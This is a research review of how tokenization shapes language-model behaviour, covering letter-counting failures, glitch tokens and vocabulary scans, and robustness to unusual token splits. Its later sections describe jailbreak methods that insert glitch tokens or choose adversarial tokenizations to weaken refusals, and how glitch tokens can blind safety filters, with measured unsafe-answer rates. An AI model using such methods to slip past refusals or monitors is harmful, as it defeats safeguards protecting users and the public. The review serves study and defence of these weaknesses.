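These results need some caution because a probe is itself trained, and it may combine scattered clues about letters into a count that the model never computes. Researchers often test for this by training a second probe on meaningless labels to see how much it can learn by itself. Datta and colleagues did not, arguing that using different words for training and testing already ruled out memorization. It does, but the probe could still be adding up the clues itself.

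Counting repeated words does not require a model to know the letters hidden inside tokens. In *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, Venkatesh (2026) asked Llama and Qwen models with one to seven billion parameters how often a word repeats in a list. The models failed, although probes recovered the right count almost perfectly from every layer after the embeddings. Venkatesh traced the error to one block, between 85% and 93% of the way through the layers, that replaced the count with a fixed wrong number. Disabling the block changed the wrong answer, which is stronger evidence of the block's role than a probe alone can give. The block did not replace the count in this way when the repeated items were digits.

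Larger models also miscount, but on much longer strings. Dai and Fan (2026), in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, gave 205 models strings of identical items to count, such as the letter "a" separated by commas. Items and separators were separate tokens, so again no letters were hidden inside longer tokens. For each model, the researchers found the longest string it could count exactly most of the time. The median limit was 50 items and the highest was 627. Beyond the limit, accuracy collapsed within a narrow range of lengths, and some answers were off by exactly one hundred.

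Written reasoning did not raise the typical limit. In 77 models that can run with reasoning on or off, the median change in the limit was zero, though the median model produced 224 times as many tokens with reasoning on. Dai and Fan suggest that notes are of little use here because the items are identical, so a model that writes "30 so far" cannot find the thirtieth item again.

The choice of symbols also affected how high a model could count. One leading model counted to 89 when commas separated the items but only to 19 when section signs did. Across 16 models and 11 combinations of symbols, however, differences between models accounted for 77% of the variation in this limit (on a logarithmic scale), while the symbols accounted for 6%.

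A limit of about 50 items matters for a monitor that has to count something across a whole document, but it cannot explain a wrong answer about "strawberry", which has ten letters.

### How much tokenization explains

The experiments on repeated items show that models can miscount even when tokenization is not the cause, but they do not rule out tokenization as another cause of errors. Researchers can test its effect by keeping the task the same and varying how many letters the model receives as separate tokens.

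*Byte Language Models* is a study of models that read bytes instead of tokens. *Byte Language Models* (2026) gives scores on CUTE, a 2024 test of spelling and editing, for what appear to be five pairs of models, each with one model that reads tokens and one that reads bytes. The ranges across the five pairs are:

| Task | Models that read tokens | Models that read bytes |
|---|---|---|
| Spell a word | 51.7–81.8% | 99.8–100% |
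| Insert a letter into a word | 17.3–31.5% | 99.2–99.8% |
| Delete a letter from a word | 24.1–41.1% | 99.2–100% |
| Insert a letter into a random string | 79.4–95.1% | 99.9–100% |
| Insert a word | 97.3–98.7% | 97.5–99.8% |

Models that read tokens are about as good as models that read bytes at inserting whole words, so they can evidently follow the instruction. They also do well with random strings, which a tokenizer usually cuts into short pieces. They fail mainly when changing a letter inside an ordinary word, where a single token may cover many letters. This is the pattern to expect if tokenization hides letters from the model. Byte models also process more units per word, and that extra computation could account for part of their lead, but it would not explain why token models do so much better on random strings than on real words.

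Larni and colleagues found a smaller effect in the same direction. They tested eight downloadable models with 2 to 32 billion parameters on English words and on random strings of the same length. The random strings averaged 1.9 characters per token and the English words 3.2. If models struggled because a string was unfamiliar, the random strings should have been harder. The difference was statistically significant in 25 of 197 comparisons, and the random strings were easier in 23 of those. The other 172 showed no clear difference, but several tasks were so easy for the larger models that a difference would have been hard to detect.

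In another of their tests, models had to give the length of an English word without written reasoning or examples. Accuracy fell from 97.7% for words of one token to 46.2% for words of six or more. Gemma 4, for example, answered eleven for "undeclared", which has ten characters. This result is harder to interpret because words with more tokens are usually longer, and longer words are more difficult for other reasons. Uzan and Pinter found almost no link between the number of tokens and errors in counting a letter. The comparison with random strings is more informative because it holds length constant.

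The weak correlations in Uzan and Pinter's data are compatible with a large effect of tokenization. All seven of their models read tokens, and the study compares words with more letters hidden inside tokens to words with fewer. It cannot show how well the same models would do if they received every letter separately. Tokenization could hurt performance on all the words even if the number of hidden letters predicts little about which ones the models get wrong.

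The evidence suggests that these errors have two causes, which often act together. Tokenization makes it harder to spell a word, edit it or find a letter's position, and the comparison with byte models suggests that this effect is large. Wrong counts also arise, at least in small models, because late layers override information that earlier layers contain. A tokenizer that exposed every letter would not fix this second problem. It is still unknown how much each cause contributes to a given model's errors, because these experiments change either the string or the model, and none gives one model the same string in two tokenizations.

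### Frontier models with and without written reasoning

The strawberry question is no longer a useful test. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) includes trials of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini from November 2025. The leading models answered the usual question correctly but made mistakes on small variations, such as "strawberry" with an extra "r" or a made-up word. These examples were selected from a few attempts, so they can't be used to estimate a failure rate. The paper also presents signs that developers had trained recent models on the question, so a correct answer may show only that the model has memorized it.

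*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests current models much more broadly. Its 544 prompts are tasks that most people can do, in groups of four close variants. The models could not use search or run code. The main score estimates how often a model gets all four variants right four times each, for sixteen correct answers in total. One of the four categories covers arithmetic, sorting, following exact rules and editing strings. The table shows scores in that category for seven of the models, at their highest setting for written reasoning and at a low one.

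| Model | Highest setting | Low setting |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 98.3% | 57.2% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 97.5% | 55.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 97.5% | 95.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 83.3% | 77.7% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 70.3% | 21.1% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 46.5% | 27.8% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 30.0% | 13.2% |

The scores look low partly because a single mistake in sixteen answers counts as a failure. If every answer had the same chance of being right and errors were independent, a score of 57.2% would mean about 97% accuracy per answer, and 98.3% would mean about 99.9%. Models also differ in how much they reason at the low setting. Across the whole test, GPT-6.2 Astra wrote an average of 14 reasoning tokens at that setting and Gemini 4 Neon wrote 787, which may be why Neon's score dropped so little.

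On tasks that involve reordering or editing a string, the highest setting raised the strict score by an average of 26 points across 18 models. Of the 132 remaining failures in simple text procedures, 111 came from the three companies' smallest and fastest models. In 42 of the 132, the model worked out the right result step by step and then wrote a different final answer.

Kelly and colleagues chose prompts that earlier models had failed, so the scores don't show how often models make mistakes in everyday use. They also give no separate score for counting letters. People also make mistakes on these tasks. When four people had to list a sentence's capital letters without tools, three left out a letter or added one.

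Written reasoning does not help every model with every task. Larni and colleagues tested Qwen3.6-27B on identifying palindromes. Reasoning lowered its accuracy from 95.2% to 88.6% when the prompt included four worked examples, but raised it from 91.9% to 95.5% when the prompt included none.

Frequent failures on short strings are now largely confined to small models and to larger models that answer with little written reasoning. Much stronger models still have trouble with long texts. Claude Fable 5, for example, lost count of identical items at 317 in Dai and Fan's test. Larni and colleagues asked their models to return the text between two character positions in a document of 200 to 500 words. With four examples, the best model was right 6.75% of the time, and no other model exceeded 0.5%. They did not test any frontier model on this task.

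A model that can run code does not have to count. Uzan and Pinter's questions all translate into simple functions, such as one that counts the r's in a string, but the program has to receive the right string. When Dai and Fan asked two models to copy a sequence of repeated items into a call to an outside tool, both began to make errors after a few hundred items. It is safer for the surrounding software to pass the original text to the program than for the model to retype it.

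### Asking a model whether an exact string is present

A developer may want a language model to judge whether a text contains a particular string, such as a password or a banned product name. This requires the model to compare characters but not to count them. The closest test in this literature is a simpler task from Larni and colleagues, in which a model decides whether a word contains a given letter. The correct answer was "yes" half the time. With four examples in the prompt, the smallest model, Qwen3.5-2B, answered correctly for about 77.5% of the English words, and the nine-billion-parameter model from the same family did so for about 93.5%. All the models with 20 billion parameters or more scored between 96.8% and 100%.

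Unlike in this task, a search for a longer string may have to match text across the boundary between two tokens. With the toy vocabulary, the tokenizer splits "west" into "w" and "est", but it splits "lowest" into "low" and "est", so "lowest" contains the letters of "west" but not the token "w". A keyword rule finds the match at once, but a judge can find it only if it has learned that "low" ends in "w". Hiraoka and Inui found that models are less reliable about the later letters of a token than about the first.

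A judge may also err in the other direction, reporting that a banned name is present when the text contains a different name with almost the same spelling. The misspelled "strawberry" caused mistakes in models that could answer the question about the normal word. Kelly and colleagues found a similar tendency in 8% of wrong answers, where the model solved a familiar version of a puzzle or accepted a false premise instead of reading the detail that had changed. This tendency can be useful when the developer cares about meaning, because it lets a judge recognize a misspelled banned word, but it is a fault when the judge is told to find an exact match.

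Even a small error rate matters when the string is rare. Suppose 1,000 of a million messages contain it, and the judge is right 99% of the time whether or not the string is there. The judge will find 990 of the 1,000 and miss 10, but it will also raise 9,990 false alarms among the other 999,000 messages. Only about one alarm in eleven will be correct.

More written reasoning would probably reduce these errors, but operators have a reason to keep it short because a filter has to check every message. With short reasoning, some of the strongest models lost about 40 points on Kelly and colleagues' strict score. For a fixed list of strings, a keyword rule is more accurate and costs less to run. The developer can run it on the original text and add the result to the judge's prompt, so the judge only has to interpret the match in context.

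## Reported glitch tokens and scans of whole vocabularies

Language models misspell some of the tokens in their vocabulary, but they can repeat nearly all of them. Rumbelow and Watkins (2023) found exceptions, which researchers now call glitch tokens, in OpenAI's models. When they asked ChatGPT to repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp", it answered "distribute", and when they asked it to repeat " TheNitromeFan", it answered "182". Each string they asked it to repeat, including the leading space, is a single token in the 50,257-entry vocabulary that GPT-2 and GPT-3 share.

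Rumbelow and Watkins found these tokens by accident. They had grouped token embeddings into clusters and looked up the token closest to the center of each, and the same few strange strings kept appearing. When they asked an early GPT-3 model to repeat the strings, it replied with evasions such as "I can't hear you", unrelated words, spellings of different words, and a few insults. The replies also varied between runs at a setting that should always give the same answer. This variation probably has little to do with glitch tokens, since a commenter on *SolidGoldMagikarp plus prompt generation*, the copy of the post on the forum LessWrong, reported it for ordinary prompts too and suggested that low numerical precision causes it.

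OpenAI appears to have fixed the problem in ChatGPT within weeks, but similar cases appeared in later models. The software developer Simon Willison reports that GPT-4 read " davidjl" as "jndl", "jspb" or "JDL". Willison (2025) also describes a test in which the Chinese models DeepSeek-V3 and R1 mistook one nonsense token for an emoji or a mathematical expression. In September 2025, GPT-5 failed to repeat the word for "population" in Abkhaz, a language of the Caucasus. It replied with a word that means "people" in Malayalam, a language of southern India. GPT-5 had evidently learned something about the Abkhaz word's meaning, but not enough to repeat the word.

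Anyone can trigger a glitch token from an ordinary chat window by typing its string, because the token is that string's canonical tokenization. A user may do so by accident if the string is a username or a product name.

An odd reply does not prove that a glitch token caused it. In July 2026, a forum post called *Opus 5 Glitch Text* described a short message, in ordinary words, that referred to text below but ended without including any. Claude Opus 5 often responded by writing the missing text itself, such as a stranger's request for advice. The post's author thinks the model treated the message as an unfinished document and continued it. Users could change the wording to get a story or a mathematical proof, which fits this explanation better than a fault in one vocabulary entry. *GlitchPatch* (Tang et al.) nevertheless cites the post as evidence that glitch tokens persist in Claude Opus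 5.

### How these tokens get into a vocabulary

Developers build the tokenizer before they train the model, often from a smaller or different collection of text. BPE creates a token for any string that is frequent enough in the tokenizer's text. If that string is rare or absent in the model's training text, its token is under-trained, and the token's embedding carries little information because training did little to improve it.

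Several of the first glitch tokens were usernames from r/counting, a Reddit forum where people take turns posting the next whole number. The token " davidjl" probably comes from the user davidjl123, who made 163,477 posts according to Willison. Commenters on the LessWrong post suggest that these names were frequent in the text used to build the tokenizer, and that OpenAI then removed the counting posts from the model's training text because they contained little besides numbers. This is a guess by outsiders, since OpenAI's paper on GPT-2 mentions no separate text for the tokenizer. *SolidGoldMagikarp III glitch token archaeology* traces other tokens to an online clothes shop's web pages, files from the game Kerbal Space Program, and a Japanese mobile game.

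Models that share a tokenizer but were trained on different text provide better evidence. *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) reports 67 confirmed under-trained tokens in GPT-2 XL and 200 in GPT-J, a model from another developer that uses GPT-2's tokenizer. " SolidGoldMagikarp" was on GPT-J's list but not GPT-2's. The developers of GPT-NeoX-20B built its tokenizer from the same dataset they used to train the model, which had only 10 confirmed under-trained tokens. OLMo, which uses that tokenizer but was trained on different text, had about 18 times as many.

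Some tokens get too little training even when the tokenizer and the model use the same text, because BPE keeps the intermediate pieces it merges into longer tokens. With the toy vocabulary built from "low", "lower", "newest" and "widest", the finished tokenizer never produces "lo" for these words, because a "w" always follows and completes "low". It also never produces "es", "l", "o", "s" or "t", so a model trained on this corpus would get no training on six of its fourteen tokens. If a user then typed "toes", the tokenizer would split it into "t", "o" and "es", none of which appeared in the model's training. The entry " TheNitrome" in GPT-2's vocabulary is an intermediate piece left over from " TheNitromeFan".

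A single document can be enough to create a token. The developers of StarCoder2, a model for computer code, published the text they built their tokenizer from, so Land and Bartolo could trace its under-trained tokens to their sources. Several long ones came from one file that repeats a dummy variable name to show how long such names can be in Java. Others came from a list of word-game solutions, sorted by dialect, that included Swiss German words.

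Vocabularies also contain tokens that no text can produce. Land and Bartolo find these unreachable tokens by applying the round-trip test to each vocabulary entry. In Cohere's Command R model, more than 1,400 emoji tokens failed this test. Text also can't produce the tokens for single bytes with values from 245 to 255, because those values never occur in valid UTF-8. A user can submit such tokens only through a service that accepts token numbers.

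### How embeddings reveal under-trained tokens

In models with separate embedding tables for input and output, learning from text changes a token's row in the input table only when that token occurs. Many developers also apply weight decay, which shrinks the model's numbers slightly at every training step. If η is the learning rate (the size of each step) and λ the strength of the decay, then a token that never occurs starts with the embedding e₀ and after T steps has

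e_T = (1 − ηλ)^T · e₀

With η = 0.0003, λ = 0.1 and 100,000 steps, about 5% of the original remains, though in practice η changes during training. The norm of an embedding, which is the square root of the sum of the squares of its numbers, shrinks by the same factor. Tokens that occur often keep receiving updates that counteract the decay. Sorting the vocabulary by norm therefore groups the tokens that rarely appeared in training at one end of the list.

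OLMo v1.7's training text is public, so Land and Bartolo could directly compare the norm of each token's embedding with how often the token occurred in that text. The norm closely followed the token's frequency, from tokens that never appeared to the most common ones.

Norms are less useful in models that use a single table for input and output, as GPT-2 and the first Gemma models do. At every step, training lowers the scores of tokens that were not the correct next token. A token that never occurs therefore does receive updates, and all such tokens move in much the same direction. Land and Bartolo average the output embeddings of some tokens that they know to be unused. Calling this average u and the embedding of token i Eᵢ, they compute

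distance = 1 − (Eᵢ · u) / (‖Eᵢ‖ ‖u‖)

where ‖u‖ is the norm of u. The distance is 0 if the two embeddings point in the same direction and 1 if they are at right angles. With u = (3, 4), for example, the embedding (6, 8) has a distance of 0 and (4, −3) has a distance of 1. Tokens with small distances are the suspects.

The shared table may also explain why many of the strange tokens Rumbelow and Watkins found were close to the average of all embeddings. They had expected these tokens to have the smallest norms.

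Both indicators depend on how the developer trained the model. An early version of OLMo used no weight decay, so Land and Bartolo had to rely on its output embeddings. Glitch tokens can also have large norms. GPT-5 shares its tokenizer with the gpt-oss models, whose embeddings are public. Some Chinese phrases from gambling and adult websites have unusually large norms in those embeddings, yet GPT-5 often fails to translate them, and the reason is unclear.

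### How the scans work

Rumbelow and Watkins ran the first scan without using embeddings. They asked a GPT-3 model to repeat each of the 50,257 tokens, and a program compared the replies with the tokens, ignoring capitalization and quotation marks. A few thousand did not match. The researchers then asked ChatGPT to repeat these in lists of 50, which left 374 tokens, or 0.7% of the vocabulary.

They called 133 of these "truly weird" and 241 "merely confused". The second group is mostly word fragments that rarely appear alone, such as "bsite", which ChatGPT repeated as "website". That error is much milder than answering "distribute" to " SolidGoldMagikarp", but both count as failures in a scan that requires exact copies.

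Land and Bartolo use embeddings to avoid testing every token. They first set aside unreachable tokens and tokens that hold only part of a character, then rank the rest by norm or distance and select the most suspicious 2%. Next, they give the model repetitive prompts in which a normal token would be a very probable continuation. If the suspect token's probability stays below 1% in all of these prompts, they confirm it as under-trained.

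Testing only the tokens selected by the ranking misses few glitch tokens. When Land and Bartolo tested all 49,575 eligible tokens in OLMo v1.7, they confirmed 191 glitch tokens, and 175 of those were among the 993 that the ranking had selected. In Llama 3 8B, they confirmed 556 of 2,540 candidates, or 0.4% of the vocabulary. Across models, they typically confirmed 0.1% to 1% of the vocabulary.

Outsiders can't rank tokens this way when a company keeps its model's embeddings secret, but they can still test strings that cause trouble in public models with the same tokenizer. Land and Bartolo found that OpenAI's models before GPT-4o mishandled many of the tokens they tested. Some strings also caused errors in Claude 2.1, but none did in the Claude 3 models, which appear to use a different tokenizer.

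Clustering is another way to narrow the search. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) observed in *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models* that glitch tokens tend to lie close together in embedding space. Their program, GlitchHunter, clusters tokens over several rounds to find the groups where glitch tokens concentrate. It did better than three simpler methods on eight open models. This kind of search could overlook a glitch token that lies far from the others.

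Wu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *GlitchMiner*, look for uncertainty in the model's predictions. A model that has just received a request to repeat a normal token should be almost sure what comes next. The entropy of its prediction,

H = −Σ p log p

summed over all possible next tokens, is then low. Suppose that only four next tokens are possible. If the model gives one of them 97% and the others 1% each, the entropy is 0.17 nats. If it gives each of them 25%, the entropy is 1.39 nats. GlitchMiner searches for tokens with high entropy. It uses the gradient, which shows how the entropy would change if the embedding moved slightly, to choose which nearby tokens to test next. In experiments on ten models, it was more accurate than earlier methods and needed fewer queries.

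However, entropy measures a model's uncertainty, not its accuracy. If a model asked to repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp" assigns nearly all its probability to "distribute", its entropy is low and its answer is wrong. A search for high entropy would rank this token low, but comparing the reply with the original string would reveal the error.

*One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) introduced GlitchQuiz, a set of three tests in which a model has to repeat a token, spell it character by character and give its length. A program can score all three answers by checking them against the token's string. Qwen3.8-27B, for example, fails at least one of these tests on "rastructure", a fragment of "Infrastructure" that has its own vocabulary entry. The spelling and length tests can reveal tokens that a model can copy even though it has not learned which characters they contain, but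 they also pick up ordinary spelling and counting mistakes.

### How the count depends on the definition

In October 2026, *GlitchPatch* by Tang and colleagues applied the three GlitchQuiz tests to every vocabulary entry of ten downloadable models. Depending on the model, between 11.86% and 19.50% of entries failed at least one test. The study also gives the number of failures under two narrower definitions, shown here as shares of each vocabulary.

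| Model | Fails repetition | Fails repetition or spelling | Fails any of the three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.1% | 12.9% | 17.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 7.8% | 10.5% | 12.4% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 8.3% | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 9.0% | 13.4% | 18.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 6.8% | 9.5% | 11.9% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 7.0% | 9.9% | 12.5% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 7.4% | 10.9% | 14.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 9.6% | 13.8% | 19.5% |
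| GLM-4.7-Flash | 7.9% | 11.0% | 13.2% |
| DeepSeek-VL2 | 8.6% | 12.4% | 15.8% |

Counting only failures of repetition removes almost half of the glitch tokens. Even so, the share for Llama-3.1-8B is about 21 times what Land and Bartolo found in Llama 3 8B, which has a vocabulary of the same size. The two versions differ somewhat, but the tests differ much more. Land and Bartolo checked only the most suspicious 2% of tokens, so they could not have flagged more than 2% of the vocabulary. They also flagged a token only if it was nearly impossible for the model to produce. If a model gave the right copy a probability of 30% and a wrong one 60%, the token would pass their test but fail GlitchQuiz, which checks only the model's answer. The *GlitchPatch* scan also included tokens that hold part of a character, for which the model had to list or count bytes.

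Combining three tests also adds up small error rates. Suppose that a model had no glitch tokens at all but made a random mistake on 2% of the questions in each test. The share of tokens with at least one mistake would be

1 − 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 ≈ 5.9%

In a vocabulary of 128,256 entries, that is about 7,500 tokens. Real errors are not this random. Tang and colleagues point out that at least 80% of each vocabulary passed the length test, so most failures probably come from the particular token rather than a general inability to count. But Hiraoka and Inui found spelling errors in about 6% of ordinary-looking tokens in LLaMA3-8B, so some entries in the third column of the table may be normal words that the model misspells.

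In the Llama and Gemma families, the larger model failed on fewer entries than the smaller one with the same vocabulary. By the broadest definition, Llama-3.1-70B had 15,878 glitch tokens and the 8-billion-parameter version had 22,026. A count of glitch tokens therefore measures a model's skill as well as the quality of its tokenizer. None of the ten models was a frontier model, and the Qwen models ran with written reasoning switched off, so the percentages may be lower for the strongest current systems.

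The share of a vocabulary made up of glitch tokens is also a poor measure of how often users encounter them. Across four standard benchmarks and the ten models, 1.9% of the questions contained one. The rate was 0.6% for school mathematics and 7.6% for programming, where unusual identifiers are common.

### Errors on text that contains glitch tokens

*GlitchPatch* tested what happens when glitch tokens appear, using three tasks built around 2,000 randomly drawn glitch tokens for each of five models. In one task, the model had to copy a sentence of 15 to 25 tokens exactly. Average accuracy was 39.5%, ranging from 33.3% for Gemma-4-E4B to 45.2% for Llama-3.1-70B. The models gave a relevant answer to 43.7% of questions about a person or thing whose name contained a glitch token. When the token was the name of a variable or function in a program, they used it correctly 52.6% of the time. For 70.7%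 of the tokens, the model failed at least one task.

These sentences had no matching versions with normal tokens, so the scores alone do not show how many errors the glitch tokens caused. But accuracy on all three tasks rose when a repair gave the models the same text in different tokens, so the tokenization must have caused a substantial part of the errors.

A model can misread a word and still give a sensible-looking answer, so a person who doesn't know the right answer would have no reason to suspect the tokenizer. In one example from the study, a model asked about "fortawesome", a project that makes icons for websites, describes a game about building forts. When the user writes "fort awesome" instead, the model describes the icons correctly.

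The same kind of error can create a blind spot in a filter. A judge that checks messages for a product name may misread the name if it is a glitch token in the judge's vocabulary. The chatbot behind the filter may still understand the name if its own vocabulary splits it into several familiar tokens. In the opposite case, the filter reads the name correctly and the chatbot misreads it. The chatbot may then give a wrong answer, but the filter misses nothing. A keyword rule finds the name in either case.

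### Unsafe answers

The early evidence that glitch tokens lead to harmful output was mostly insults. *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models* reports an abusive reply from one of OpenAI's GPT-3 models to a token that consists mainly of question marks. Rumbelow and Watkins had received nearly the same insult from a related model. An insult does not show that a model would help with a dangerous request. The paper also reports that replies to glitch tokens averaged 199 tokens, compared with 59 for replies to normal tokens.

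Two later studies tested harmful requests directly. *One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel* reports an average unsafe rate of 96.36% before any repair. *GlitchPatch*, by several of the same researchers, reports an average of 23.4%. It inserted a glitch token into each of 1,000 harmful requests for each of three models. Mistral-7B gave unsafe answers to 30.9% of them, Qwen3.8-27B to 22.1% and Llama-3.1-70B to 17.3%. A language model judged the answers and agreed with two human annotators on 93% of a sample of 100.

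Much of the difference may come from how the *GlitchPatch* study chose its tokens. It drew them at random from all entries that had failed at least one test. Many of these are mild cases, and between 15% and 29%, depending on the model, failed only the length test. A token whose length a model gets wrong may have no effect on whether the model refuses. The rate will be much higher if an experimenter selects the tokens with the strongest effects, or tries several and counts a request as a success as soon as one of them works. For example, if independent attempts each succeed 23.4% of the time, at least one of twelve will succeed in about 96% of cases. The choice of models and the rules for judging an answer unsafe can also change the rate. Tang and colleagues describe their lower figure as reproducing the earlier findings and do not explain the gap.

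The 23.4% therefore describes the effect of a randomly chosen glitch token on these three models. It is not an upper limit on what a determined attacker could achieve, and the 96.36% does not predict what happens when a user types a glitch token by accident. The 23.4% also includes requests that the models would have answered without a glitch token. The *GlitchPatch* study does not report the unsafe rate for those requests on their own. However, the rate fell to 6.1% when its repair changed the tokens but not the text, so most of the unsafe answers depended on how the text was tokenized.

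*One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel* also reports effects on commercial models and moderation systems, and its authors notified nine providers, including OpenAI and Anthropic. The study reports that the same glitch tokens can affect models with different tokenizers. An under-trained embedding can explain this only if the other model's vocabulary contains the same token, also under-trained. Qwen and Llama 3, for example, both extended an OpenAI tokenizer and inherited some of its junk tokens. If the other tokenizer splits the string into familiar pieces, the effect must have another cause, such as the unusual text itself.

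## Experiments on refusals and classifiers when the tokenization changes

After ordinary training, a model may understand a harmful request that is split into unusual tokens but still not refuse it. Researchers have tested how trained models respond to such requests, using models small enough to run on their own computers. Most of these experiments keep the text identical and change only the tokens.

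### Accuracy on the same text in different tokens

Zheng and colleagues tested three chat models on 20 benchmarks with three tokenizations of each prompt: the canonical one, a random one that splits the text into smaller pieces, and one with a token for every character. The table shows accuracy on ARC-C, a set of hard multiple-choice questions from school science exams, and the average share of its canonical score that each model kept across all 20 benchmarks.

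| Model | ARC-C, canonical | ARC-C, random | ARC-C, characters | Share kept, random | Share kept, characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 86.4% | 84.6% | 83.8% | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 76.2% | 62.1% | 53.8% | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 77.0% | 39.6% | 32.4% | 73.1% | 62.0% |

On ARC-C, Qwen lost 1.8 points with random splits and 2.6 with single characters, while OLMo lost 37.4 and 44.6. Nearly all the questions have four options, so guessing would be right about 25% of the time, and OLMo's 32.4% is not far above that. Guessing also inflates the shares in the last two columns, because a model that guessed every answer would still keep about a third of OLMo's canonical ARC-C score.

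The three models rank in the same order by accuracy under canonical tokenization and by the share of that accuracy they kept when the tokenization changed, so Zheng and colleagues suggest that stronger models are generally more robust. Three models are limited evidence for a trend, and accuracy on a single benchmark can be a poor guide to robustness. Llama and OLMo scored almost the same on ARC-C under canonical tokenization, but OLMo lost more than twice as many points as Llama when the tokenization changed.

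Much of this robustness appears when developers train a model to follow instructions. Base models, which have only learned to continue text, answered character-level prompts with garbled words such as "Yoou" and "haviin". At best, 31.7% of the words they wrote were among the 10,000 most common in English. Supervised fine-tuning, the first round of training on example instructions and answers, brought most of the improvement. Zheng and colleagues think models mistake unusual splits for misspellings, and that a base model then continues in the same style, while a tuned model has learned that its answer need not resemble the question.

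Jain, Day and Can (2026), in *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, tested OLMo-2-7B on a set of programming problems throughout its training. Its success on prompts split into tokens at random rose slowly during pretraining and sharply at supervised fine-tuning, in step with its success on canonically tokenized prompts. The model solved some problems only when the prompt was tokenized non-canonically.

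Changing the tokenization can also help with spelling. Zheng and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B the same strings in two tokenizations. When every character was its own token, the model's accuracy at counting a letter rose from 66.5% to 73.5%, but its score on CUTE, a test of spelling and editing, fell from 68.0% to 52.7%. The instructions were also split into single characters, which may have hurt the model more than seeing the letters helped. The largest improvement came from a smaller change. Llama's tokenizer groups the digits of a long number in threes from the left, and grouping them from the right, as people do with commas, raised accuracy on ten-digit addition and subtraction from 36.5% to 70.2%.

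### Languages other than English

English is an easy case because it dominates the text used to build most vocabularies and train most models. Ghosh and Jyothi (2026) tested three chat models in 27 languages on six tasks in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*. With random tokenizations, Llama-3.1-8B lost on average about 24% of the score it got with canonical tokenization, Qwen3-8B 11% and Gemma-3-12B 10%. When the text was split into single characters, the losses were 41%, 16% and 21%.

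In one model family, Qwen3, random splits hurt the larger model slightly less. On a reading task, the loss fell from 14.6% for the model with four billion parameters to 10.8% for the one with 14 billion. On school mathematics, it fell from 21.1% to 16.2%.

Finer splits make a prompt longer, and the extra length could itself lower accuracy. To test this, Ghosh and Jyothi repeated the ARC test, in translation, with non-canonical tokenizations that were at most 5% longer than the canonical one. English accuracy only fell from 88.0% to 87.9%, but Hungarian fell from 78.9% to 71.1% and Arabic from 78.3% to 73.0%. The average loss across 24 languages was about 2.8 points, so length can't explain all of the loss. The loss was smaller than with unrestricted random splits, but tokenizations of nearly the same length as the canonical one also tend to differ from it in fewer places.

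A small drop in score doesn't always mean that a model is robust. Qwen3's tokenizer already splits Gujarati text almost into single characters, and a typical test sentence has only about 13 possible tokenizations, compared with about 10⁶⁰ for Gemma. When Gujarati questions were split into single characters, Qwen lost 1.5 points and Gemma lost 10.4, but Qwen's input had hardly changed. Ghosh and Jyothi left such languages out of their main comparison for this reason.

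Their tests measure accuracy rather than refusals. They note that researchers had shown tokenization attacks on refusals only in English, so it is unknown whether refusals are also more fragile in languages where changing the tokenization harms understanding more.

### Why most splits are harmless and a few are not

A random tokenization changes many tokens at once. To isolate the effect of a single change, Wolf and colleagues split one token at a time in twenty harmless sentences, trying all 526 possible splits. They measured how each split changed the probability of a fixed continuation under the base version of OLMo-2-7B. The median split raised the loss by 0.11 nats, which makes the continuation about 10% less probable, but 39.2% of the splits made it more probable.

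The largest effect came from the sentence "The river had carved a deep canyon over". Splitting "river" into "riv" and "er" raised the loss by 4.02 nats, making the continuation about 56 times less probable. The top tenth of the splits that raised the loss accounted for a third of the total increase.

It is hard to predict which splits will matter. The choice of sentence explained 17.9% of the variation in the effect, and adding seven properties of the split, such as the token's rarity and the cut's position, raised this only to 21.0%. The sensitive places also change when a developer turns a base model into a chat model, so a list made for one version would not work for the next.

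Wolf and colleagues then made up to twenty random splits in a row. The loss rose with the number of splits in all sixteen test sentences, but at different rates. Differences between sentences accounted for 43% of the variation, the rise common to all sentences for 36%, and the choice of splits for 21%. In nine sentences each new split raised the loss more than the one before, and in four it raised it less. Two tokenizations with the same number of splits can therefore have very different effects, and a safety test that tries only a few random ones per prompt can miss the most damaging.

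### Refusals of harmful requests

An attacker can exploit this unevenness by choosing a tokenization that weakens a model's refusal but leaves the request understandable. *Adversarial Tokenization* (Geh, Shao and Van den Broeck, 2025) introduced this attack and tested it on Llama 3 (one billion parameters), Gemma 2 (two billion) and OLMo 2 (seven billion). StrongREJECT, an automatic judge, scored each answer from 0 for a refusal to 1 for a full and relevant answer. On AdvBench, a common collection of harmful requests, the average score rose from 0.023 to 0.275 for Llama, from 0.020 to 0.150 for Gemma and from 0.015 to 0.214 for OLMo.

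A score of 0.275 can come from a few complete answers or from many partial ones, so these averages are not success rates. Of the three attacks in the study that change the text, the best scored 0.073 on Llama, 0.429 on Gemma and 0.447 on OLMo. Changing the tokens alone was the strongest single method only on Llama.

Wolf and colleagues measured how often the same kind of attack succeeds. They used 200 AdvBench requests and counted an answer as a success if Llama Guard 3, a language model trained as a safety classifier, judged it unsafe. The table shows the results for chat models without extra training. The models used greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token.

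| Model | Unsafe answers, canonical | Unsafe answers, attacked |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 0% | 40.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.0% | 32.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 3.0% | 38.5% |

The 95% interval for OLMo's rate is about ±6.7 percentage points. When the model instead sampled its answers randomly from its predictions, 45.8% were unsafe.

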